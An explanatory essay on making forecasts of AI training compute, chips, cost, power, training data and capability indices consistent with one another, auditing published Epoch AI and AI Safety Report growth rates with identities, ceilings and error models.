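# Making projections of AI compute, data and capability consistent with one another

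## The indicators, and why separate projections of them conflict

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend past trends. An analyst fits a line to past measurements of a quantity, such as the computation used to train the largest models, and extends it to 2030 or beyond. Analysts do the same for computer chips, spending, electricity, training data and scores on tests of ability, usually one series at a time. But these quantities depend on one another. Developers can only train models on chips that have been made, and the cost of a set of chips is their number times their price. Projections that each look reasonable may therefore be unable to all come true.

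Even projections of a single quantity can seem to conflict. In September 2025, *AI in 2030*, a study by the research group Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that training the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much computation as training the largest models at the time. Five months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the same quantity could grow 125-fold by 2030. The first number is eight times the second, but whether the projections disagree depends on what each one counts and the date from which it measures growth.

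### What the indicators measure

An indicator is a measured quantity tracked over time. The indicator here is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how many operations each performs per second, and how long the run lasts (the training time). Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI cites reports that training time for frontier models, the most advanced of their day, has settled at around two months.

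Spending has two common measures, which differ by a factor of about ten. The hardware in a frontier training cluster costs billions of dollars. A single training run costs less because it uses only part of the hardware's working life; Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million. Power is the rate at which the chips and the rest of the data center draw electricity, and it exceeded 100 megawatts for the largest runs of 2025. Dataset size is the amount of material a model trains on, usually measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

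Two further indicators represent capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For the best models of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give 2.5 hours at 50% success and only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

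### Growth factors and logarithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5x a year. After five years at that pace, the first point on an ordinary graph is about one three-thousandth as high as the last, too low to see. Analysts therefore use a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes up as much room as the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Growth by a constant multiple each year then appears as a straight line.

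The growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year, and the log growth rate is the logarithm of that factor. Growth of 5x a year can also be written as a doubling every 5.2 months, or as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. Over three years at this rate, the growth factors multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, while the log growth rates add to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1, and 10 to the power 2.1 is also about 125.

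The same rule holds across indicators. If a cluster's computing power doubles and the training run becomes 1.5 times as long, training compute triples, and in logarithms 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48. The main technical reason for working in logarithms is that sums are much easier to adjust than products. The ECI doesn't need to be converted, because its frontier has risen by a roughly constant 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and those gains can be added directly.

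### The 1,000-fold and 125-fold projections

Epoch AI's thousandfold increase is consistent with its assumed growth of 4x to 5x a year, since five years at 4x give a factor of 1,024. The study's end point of 10²⁹ FLOP implies a starting point of about 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 125-fold figure is harder to trace, because Bengio and colleagues don't explain how they derived it. It probably comes from three years of growth at 5x a year, the rate they report. But three years is too short, since in February 2026 the start of 2030 was almost four years away and its end almost five. Elsewhere in the chapter, they extend the same rate to get roughly 3,000-fold growth, which takes five years. A technical supplement counts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and gives 10,000-fold growth on trend. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The multiples can be compared by converting each into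 the size of a training run in FLOP.

| Projection | Starting point | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 1,000-fold | Leading models of 2025, about 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Bengio and colleagues, 125-fold | Unstated; 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁸ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Bengio and colleagues, 3,000-fold | "Today"; 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ to 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Bengio and colleagues, 10,000-fold | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

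The largest disagreement in the table lies inside the safety report, between 125 and 3,000.

The difference in starting point quite possibly explains most of the eightfold gap with Epoch AI. At 5x a year, compute doubles in the five months between the two publications, so a later start accounts for a factor of two. The choice of starting model matters more. Grok 4 was already available when *AI in 2030* appeared, and reaching 10²⁹ FLOP from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ requires only 200-fold growth, which is close to 125-fold. "By 2030" is also imprecise, because compute on trend grows by another factor of five between the first day of that year and the last.

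Differences in definition explain less of the conflict, because both projections count raw operations in the largest training runs. Neither counts effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. An efficiency gain of 3x a year, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues report, would make a five-year projection 243 times higher. Including all notable models, rather than only the largest training runs, would make some difference. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* has the compute of all notable models growing 4.4x a year since 2010, which gives about 1,650-fold growth over five years, compared with 3,125-fold at 5x.

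The last possible source of conflict is the limits that the projections assume. Bengio and colleagues say that the 125-fold growth could happen "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips, or data", but 125-fold is very unlikely to be the most that those limits allow. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which they cite, estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times Grok 4's training compute, will likely be possible by 2030. Power would be the first constraint to bind, and chip manufacturing the second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a much lower limit. It finds that if runs can last no more than three months, those beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient because of the time that present technology needs to move data between and within chips. This limit is only 40 times Grok 4's compute and would rule out the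 1,000-fold projection unless developers accept longer runs or find better technology.

Both headline figures are based on training compute growing 4x to 5x a year, with the rates taken mostly from the same data, so they are not evidence of a dispute about how fast it is growing.

### Base forecasts that cannot all be true

Other conflicts remain after dates and definitions have been checked. A base forecast is the projection of one indicator from its own history, before any adjustment for the others. Three base forecasts taken from Epoch AI's published rates show the problem. Training compute grows 5x a year. The computing power of frontier training clusters grows at close to 2.3x a year, according to *AI in 2030*. Training time grows 1.4x a year, on Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020. If each run fills one cluster, compute is computing power multiplied by time,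 so it should grow by 2.3 × 1.4, or about 3.2x a year. After five years, the direct forecast of compute is nine times the forecast from its two parts. Some of the gap comes from the samples, which cover different machines and years, and some from developers who spread a run over several data centres. Even so, a forecaster can't use all three rates together without adjusting them.

A set of forecasts is coherent when it satisfies every equation known to link the quantities. Reconciliation means adjusting base forecasts to make them coherent, usually by the smallest weighted change. In the example, the log growth rates of clusters and training time add up to 0.51, while that of compute is 0.70, leaving a gap of 0.19. A forecaster who trusts all three forecasts equally subtracts a third of the gap from compute and adds a third to each of the other two. The result is 4.3x for compute, 2.7x for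 clusters and 1.6x for training time, and the product of the last two now matches the first. A forecaster who considers some forecasts less reliable adjusts those more.

Some links between indicators are upper limits rather than equations. When Epoch AI made its projection, a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips. That capacity was growing 2.3x a year, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing 4x to 5x. If runs do not get longer, the share that one run occupies roughly doubles each year and would pass 100% sometime between 2030 and 2032. A similar limit applies to companies. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories' chip capacity to grow about 4x in 2026, faster than the industry's as a whole. They can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its capacity,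 but not once they hold nearly all of it.

Forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. In base-10 logarithms, it measures the ratio between the two. If the forecast is 10²⁹ FLOP and the largest run of 2030 uses 5 × 10²⁸, the error is −0.3, which means the forecast was twice the actual value. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Published growth rates often come with a confidence interval instead, which covers only uncertainty about the past rate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its 5x annual growth rate is 4x to 6x. Over five years, even that range compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold growth, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between the two headline figures. A prediction interval for 2030 would have to be wider, because individual runs scatter around the trend and the trend may change.

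### Who relies on the projections

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the decisions of government officials who set national policy, investors who allocate capital and laboratory leaders who plan research. They consider compute trends one of the better inputs to these decisions because the trends follow from the economics of hardware. They also complain that most forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome, and they ask for conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to the trajectory if investment fell. Separate projections are badly suited to this because a forecaster who lowers the projection for spending cannot know how far to lower those for compute and power unless something connects them.

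Conflicting projections are costly for energy planners because power plants and grid connections take years to build. The International Energy Agency, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, or grow about 1.25x a year counting from 2025. Epoch AI puts the growth in AI's energy demand at around 1.6x a year, which would be about tenfold over five years. The two may well define AI use differently, but a planner has to choose a single figure for the megawatts needed.

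Regulators can also use such projections to estimate how many models a law would cover if it imposes duties above a compute threshold. Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute through 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios differ in their assumptions about investment in the largest training run, the number of models per year, and how many of those models come close to the largest in compute.

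### Fitting, reconciling and shrinking

Fitting, reconciling and shrinking a growth rate are separate operations. Fitting estimates the rate from the history of one indicator. Reconciliation changes it to agree with the rates of other indicators. Shrinkage needs no other indicator. It moves the rate part of the way toward a simpler reference value to reduce its expected error, since a rate estimated from a short and noisy history may be steep partly by chance. The usual reference is the no-change baseline, the forecast that a quantity stays at its latest value. Moving halfway there cuts a base-10 log growth rate of 0.7 to 0.35, so 5x a year becomes 2.2x.

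Reconciliation is the easiest of the three to overrate, because its result looks orderly. In the example above, it raised the growth of training time from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. Starting from two months in 2025, training runs would then last nearly two years by 2030, although Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. The three forecasts now agree, but the one for training time has almost certainly become worse. A forecaster could tell from the equation that at least one base forecast was wrong, but not which one. Forecasts can also be coherent from the start and still be badly wrong. Today's values of chips, speed, time and compute satisfy every identity that links them, so a forecast that holds them all constant is coherent. In recent years, such a forecast of training compute would have been too low by a factor of five after twelve months.

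## Fitting a baseline trend to each indicator

A base forecast starts with a growth rate, which depends heavily on which measurements the forecaster fits. The effect of this choice is easiest to see for training compute, because Epoch AI published the rate for each choice in its study of the years 2010 to May 2024.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

The study's database holds compute estimates for 333 notable models, which qualify by being highly cited, setting a record on a recognised benchmark, having historical importance or reaching many users. From these, Epoch AI picks out the frontier, which it defines as every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It takes the logarithm of each model's compute and fits a straight line:

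log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a is the height of the line at the starting date. Least-squares regression finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the log growth rate. For the frontier models it is about 0.72, a growth factor of 5.3x a year.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws a random sample of the same size from the same models, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others drop out. It refits the line to that sample, repeats this many times (1,000 in the study's comparison of models), and keeps the middle 90% of the slopes, here 4.9x to 5.7x. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which models happened to be in the sample. It would be just as narrow if the forecaster had chosen the wrong sort of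 model, or if the true trend were curved.

### How the sample changes the rate

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| Top 10 at release, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Top 10 at release, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
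| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) |

Several of these intervals don't overlap, although all the rows draw on one database. The kind of rule used to define the frontier matters more than the number of models it includes. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15x and 5.44x over the full period, but an earlier Epoch AI paper counted models that were a set distance above the average of their two-year window, and that rule gives only 3.7x on the same data.

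AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2017, used far more compute than other models of their day, most of it to simulate games that served as training data. Leaving them out barely changes a single trend line fitted to the whole period. But Epoch AI also found that frontier growth slowed around 2018, so it fitted two lines that meet at a bend. The AlphaGo systems fall just before the bend, so including them raises the point where the lines meet, and the later line then rises less steeply to reach the models of 2024. Five more years of growth at the later rate would multiply compute by 390 with the two systems included and by 1,300 without them. The case for excluding them is reasonable, since they have little in common with the language models that forecasters now care about, but it is a judgement made after seeing the data.

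The 9.5x growth for language models is also a poor guide to the future, because language models began small and were catching up with the largest AI systems. After they caught up around 2020, their growth fell to about 5x.

Epoch AI summarizes its results as growth of 4x to 5x a year and checks this range by starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. At those rates, the largest model of December 2023 would have used 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁵. However, the data used to estimate the range already included Gemini Ultra, which weakens this test. Using only models from before GPT-3, the fitted rates would have been 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

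The latest estimate, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, is the 5x a year used in the running example. It covers the top 5 language models rather than the top 10 and starts in 2020, so it leaves out the AlphaGo systems and most of the catching up. Compute grew about 10,000-fold over that period.

### A fixed line or a random walk

There are two common ways to turn a growth rate into a forecast. The regression above assumes a fixed line:

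yₜ = a + μt + eₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the indicator in year t, μ is the log growth rate and eₜ is the distance by which that year misses the line. The misses are independent, so an unusually large model this year is no reason to expect another next year. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a random walk, growth still averages μ a year (the drift), but each year starts from the level where the last one ended, so a shock nₜ changes the level permanently. If this year's largest training run uses twice as much compute as the trend implied, the forecast for 2030 doubles under a random walk but hardly changes under a fixed line.

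Training compute probably has shocks of both sorts. A data center finished early is still available for the next model, but AlphaGo Zero's unusually large training run didn't require any developer to use as much compute on its next model. The choice also affects the estimated growth rate. The usual estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known run grew from 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4.3x a year. That is less than the 5x from regression, partly because GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time. Over five years, the lower rate gives 1,400-fold growth instead of 3,100-fold.

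The best evidence on how far such forecasts miss comes from the costs of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the error of a forecaster who averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average h years from the latest value. New shocks pile up along the way. If each has variance K², then h of them contribute hK². The estimated drift is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies it by h, it contributes h²K²/m. Together:

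error variance = K²(h + h²/m)

This assumes independent, normally distributed shocks and a known K. If a forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had become cheaper by a statistically significant amount. For each past year with enough data, they fitted the drift to the five preceding changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large. To match their size, Farmer and Lafond had to let each year's shock carry over partly into the next, with a parameter of 0.63 for every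 technology. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 0.25, so the 0.63 may be making up for other faults in the model. Errors fell as the fitting window lengthened from 4 years to 16, which suggests that old data were still useful.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The 53 technologies were chosen using their full histories, so the test leaves out some whose progress stalled, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would stall. More importantly, the results are about unit costs. Farmer and Lafond remark in an appendix that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Training compute is closer to production, since it rises with how much developers decide to spend.

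When a trend over time forecasts badly, using a second indicator doesn't necessarily help. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time alone with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors have the same sign and a similar size.

### How the interval widens over five years

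Suppose training compute grows 5x a year, the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, and K is 0.2 in base-10 logarithms. Growth then falls between 3.2x and 7.9x in about two years out of three. This value of K is an assumption, but it lies between the figures Farmer and Lafond give for computer memory (DRAM) and DNA sequencing, which are 0.17 and 0.36 in the same units.

The table compares the random walk with a fixed line fitted to six yearly values that scatter around it by the same 0.2. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by the factor shown gives the lower and upper ends of a 90% prediction interval.

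| Years ahead | Central growth | h + h²/m | Factor, random walk | Factor, fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 25x | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 125x | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 625x | 7.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3,125x | 10 | 11 | 4.9 |

After five years, the random walk's interval runs from about 285-fold to 34,000-fold growth, whereas compounding the confidence interval for the rate alone gave only 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold.

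At five years, half of the variance comes from new shocks and half from error in the rate. A longer history reduces only the error in the rate. With 15 past changes, the factor would fall from 11 to 7, and knowing the rate perfectly would lower it only to 5.4. Letting shocks carry over, as in the 0.63 model, raises the factor to 21, and having to estimate K from five changes would on its own raise it to 22.

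The top of the range is not a serious possibility, although the indicator's history alone does not rule it out. Growth of 34,000-fold from Grok 4 would mean a training run of 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 80 times what Epoch AI expects power and chip supply to allow by 2030.

### Making a capability series

Unlike compute, capability has no countable unit, so researchers have to construct a capability series before they can fit a line to it. A single benchmark is not enough, because its scores stay near 0% until models are good enough to attempt it, then level off near 100% within a year or two.

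Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale using a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

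Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. They did not use release dates or training compute in the estimation, so their method did not assume the roughly steady rise in capability that they found over time.

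The scores don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ECI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the WinoGrande scale, so 0.55 units corresponds to about 13 ECI points. The ECI's frontier growth of 14 points a year is therefore 0.7 of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Epoch AI had set the two models 40 points apart, the same progress would be 28 points a year.

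A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests them on images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. The published ECI is now the mean of that distribution, with a 90% credible interval around it. The noise in the scores can differ between benchmarks, and it shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version, which rates 264 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no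 uncertainty because they define the scale, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

The new version has a weakness at the top of the range. Its probability distribution for scores excludes exact values of 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI moves them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the results depend on that choice. This may be because, under the equation, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above. The best models score 100% most often, so the problem is probably worst at the frontier, which forecasters use to fit their trend.

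Epoch AI calculated the trend of 14 points a year from scores it downloaded on 1 September, before the change. It fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record among reasoning models when they were released, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Using only record-setters leaves few data points and favours models whose estimated scores were too high by luck. To get a prediction interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index and added the scatter of models around each line. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

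A random walk would have given a lower forecast because it starts from the latest record instead of the trend line. On 1 September the record was still 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, while the line had reached 165. Adding four months of growth to the record gives 167. The record stays flat between releases, so a forecast that starts from it looks worse and worse until a new model arrives. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

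### Straight lines in index points and in log compute

A straight line in log compute describes growth in a physical count, the number of operations, while a straight line in ECI points describes equal steps on a scale whose spacing comes from the logistic equation. A different S-shaped curve might rank the models in nearly the same order but space them differently, and the ECI trend would then no longer be straight. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

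Within the model, a step of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the index is already a kind of logarithm. The odds are the expected score divided by the shortfall from 100%. At the slopes given earlier, a 14-point step multiplies them by 19 on ARC-AGI and by 3 on WeirdML.

A straight-line trend in compute or capability implies a straight-line trend in the other only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and if algorithms and everything else that affects capability improve at a steady pace. These conditions can easily fail, as they did recently. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, but over part of that period the slope of the ECI frontier rose from 6 points a year for non-reasoning models to 14 for reasoning models. Extending the older trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but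 the actual record was 162.

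## The equations and ceilings that link compute, cost, power and data

A forecaster who has fitted a growth rate to each indicator can test the rates against the links between the indicators. The meaning of a mismatch depends on the type of link. An identity, such as cost equals quantity times price, is true by definition. If a set of growth rates violates an identity, at least one rate is wrong or the rates describe different things. An empirical relation is a pattern found in data, and developers can break it by changing how they train models. A ceiling is a limit that a projection cannot pass, and it has no effect until the projection reaches it.

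In the table, utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Link | Type | In logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time | Identity | Linear |
| Cost = compute ÷ computation per dollar | Identity | Linear |
| Energy = power × time | Identity | Linear |
| Installed stock = last year's stock + new chips − retired chips | Identity | Not linear |
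| Data center power = chips + cooling, networking and the rest | Identity | Not linear |
| Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens | Empirical relation, close to an identity | Linear |
| Tokens ≈ 20 × parameters | Empirical relation | Linear |
| Chips in one run ≤ installed stock | Ceiling | Linear |
| Utilisation ≤ 100% | Ceiling | Linear |

### Products and sums

The first identity gives the number of chips needed for a training run, such as Grok 4's, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts an H100's speed at 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumes 40% utilisation. In two months, or 5.3 million seconds, one H100 performs about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, so Grok 4's run needs about 240,000 of them. That is plausible, since Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 data center at 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025.

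Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and constant factors drop out of the growth rates. Checking growth rates therefore can't reveal a wrong constant. If utilisation were 30% instead of 40% in every run, no growth rate would change.

When a quantity is a sum, its growth factor is the average of its parts' growth factors, weighted by their shares of the total, and those shares shift when the parts grow at different rates. The stock of AI chips is an example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, which means they sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales then grow 2.5x every year and no chips retire, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026, 2.6x in 2027 and 2.5x in 2028. The stock's growth rate changes even though that of sales is constant,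 so no single equation relates their log growth rates in every year.

Total power is also a sum of parts that can grow at different rates, so its growth rate can change from year to year. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, an article on Stanford University's AI Index 2026, puts the power use of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which chips used 11.8. If the chips' power doubles every year and the rest grows 1.5x, the total grows 1.70x in the first year and 1.73x in the second. Forecasters usually avoid this by treating total power as a fixed multiple of chip power. Epoch AI uses a multiple of roughly two, but the Stanford figures imply 2.5.

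Dean's forecast uses a similar shortcut. It multiplies 1.35x a year for better chips by 1.65x for more chips to get 2.25x annual growth in the world's stock of AI computing power. Those two rates describe the chips made in a year, not the stock, but the shortcut introduces little error here because both production and stock grow about 2.3x a year between 2024 and 2027 in Dean's yearly figures. Dean then multiplies the 2.25x by 1.5x, for the leading company's rising share, to get 3.4x for that company's computing power. Because each rate is derived from the ones before it, the rates don't need to be reconciled afterwards.

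### Parameters and tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. The count is approximate because it leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Tokens are counted each time they are processed, so a text processed twice counts twice.

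The factor of 20 is a finding about efficiency. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes to find which size predicts text best for a given amount of compute. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing parameters with tokens ÷ 20 in the equation for compute C gives

tokens = √(20C / 6)

DeepMind's Chinchilla model fits this rule. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute-optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so its logarithm grows half as fast as that of compute.

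Developers often choose a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the first relation implies that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The square-root rule gives 11.3 trillion tokens for the same compute.

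Reasoning training has also made the amount of compute used less dependent on the amount of human-made data. Epoch AI notes that in this stage DeepSeek's R1 model learned from trillions of tokens that it generated from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. Anyone projecting "training data" therefore has to state whether the figure includes model-generated text.

### Auditing the rates in *AI in 2030*

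Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives growth rates for most of these quantities, and a few rates from other sources fill the gaps. The table shows the results of multiplying the rates for linked quantities, with 4.5x as the midpoint for compute growth.

| Link | Rates that go in | Implied rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy = power × time | 2.1x, 1.4x | 2.9x | About 3x |
| Cluster performance = cost × performance per dollar | 1.9x, 1.3x | 2.5x | 2.3x to 2.5x |
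| Compute = energy × computation per unit of energy | 3x, 1.34x | 4.0x | 4x to 5x |
| Compute = chips × speed × time | 1.7x, 1.4x, 1.5x | 3.6x | 4x to 5x |
| Compute = cost × computation per dollar | 2.5x, 1.3x | 3.25x | 4x to 5x |
| Tokens = √(20C / 6) | 4.5x | 2.1x | 2.7x |

The energy rates describe the past consistently, but they don't work as a forecast because the study also expects training runs to stop getting longer. Energy would then grow only as fast as power, at 2.1x a year.

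A separate projection in the study, for the electricity use of all AI data centers, contains an arithmetic conflict that can be found using only the identities. The projection starts from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023, assumes that use doubles every year, and arrives at 640 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.4% of world demand. But doubling every year for seven years would give 1,280 terawatt-hours. The study also estimates emissions of 124 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to only 310 terawatt-hours. That is 1.2% of world demand, which is the share given in the study's summary.

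The rates for chips, speed and time come from Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, as Heffernan reports it. They multiply to 3.6x, which is below 4x to 5x. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in period, because Epoch AI gets similar growth when it fits compute over the same years, 3.3x with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x without them.

The growth rates for compute and data are consistent only if developers have been moving away from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, annual growth of 4.5x in compute and 2.7x in tokens leaves 1.67x for parameters. Tokens per parameter then rise by 2.7 ÷ 1.67, or about 1.6x a year, so a ratio of 20 would reach about 220 after five years. Developers may really be making this change, and Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of 39 is a step in that direction. But the calculation assumes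 that the two rates cover the same models. If the 2.7x includes the years when language models were still catching up with the largest AI systems, the matching rate for compute is nearer the 9.5x a year that Epoch AI found for notable language models. Tokens per parameter would then fall by about a quarter each year.

### Why cost and compute disagree

The cost rates leave the largest gap. Growth in spending and price-performance together accounts for 3.25x growth in compute a year, leaving a factor of nearly 1.4x a year unaccounted for. Over five years, that gap compounds to about 5x.

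Number formats could explain part of the gap. A chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but training compute counts each as one operation. If the 1.3x compares chips at a fixed precision, it excludes the gain from switching to smaller formats. Epoch AI finds that new formats have taken three to four years to spread widely. A doubling over that time is a gain of 1.2x to 1.26x a year, or between half and three quarters of the gap on a log scale. However, the compute trend goes back to 2010, and moving from 32 bits to 8 since then amounts to only two doublings, or about 1.1x a year.

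Higher utilisation can't explain much of the gap for long. If it accounted for the whole gap, utilisation would rise from Dean's 40% to 100% in less than three years.

The mismatch most likely comes from differences between samples, because the figures agree when cost and performance are measured on the same machines. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months (2.5x a year) and their hardware cost every 13 months (1.9x a year). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.3x a year for performance per dollar, the same as the separate estimate for chips.

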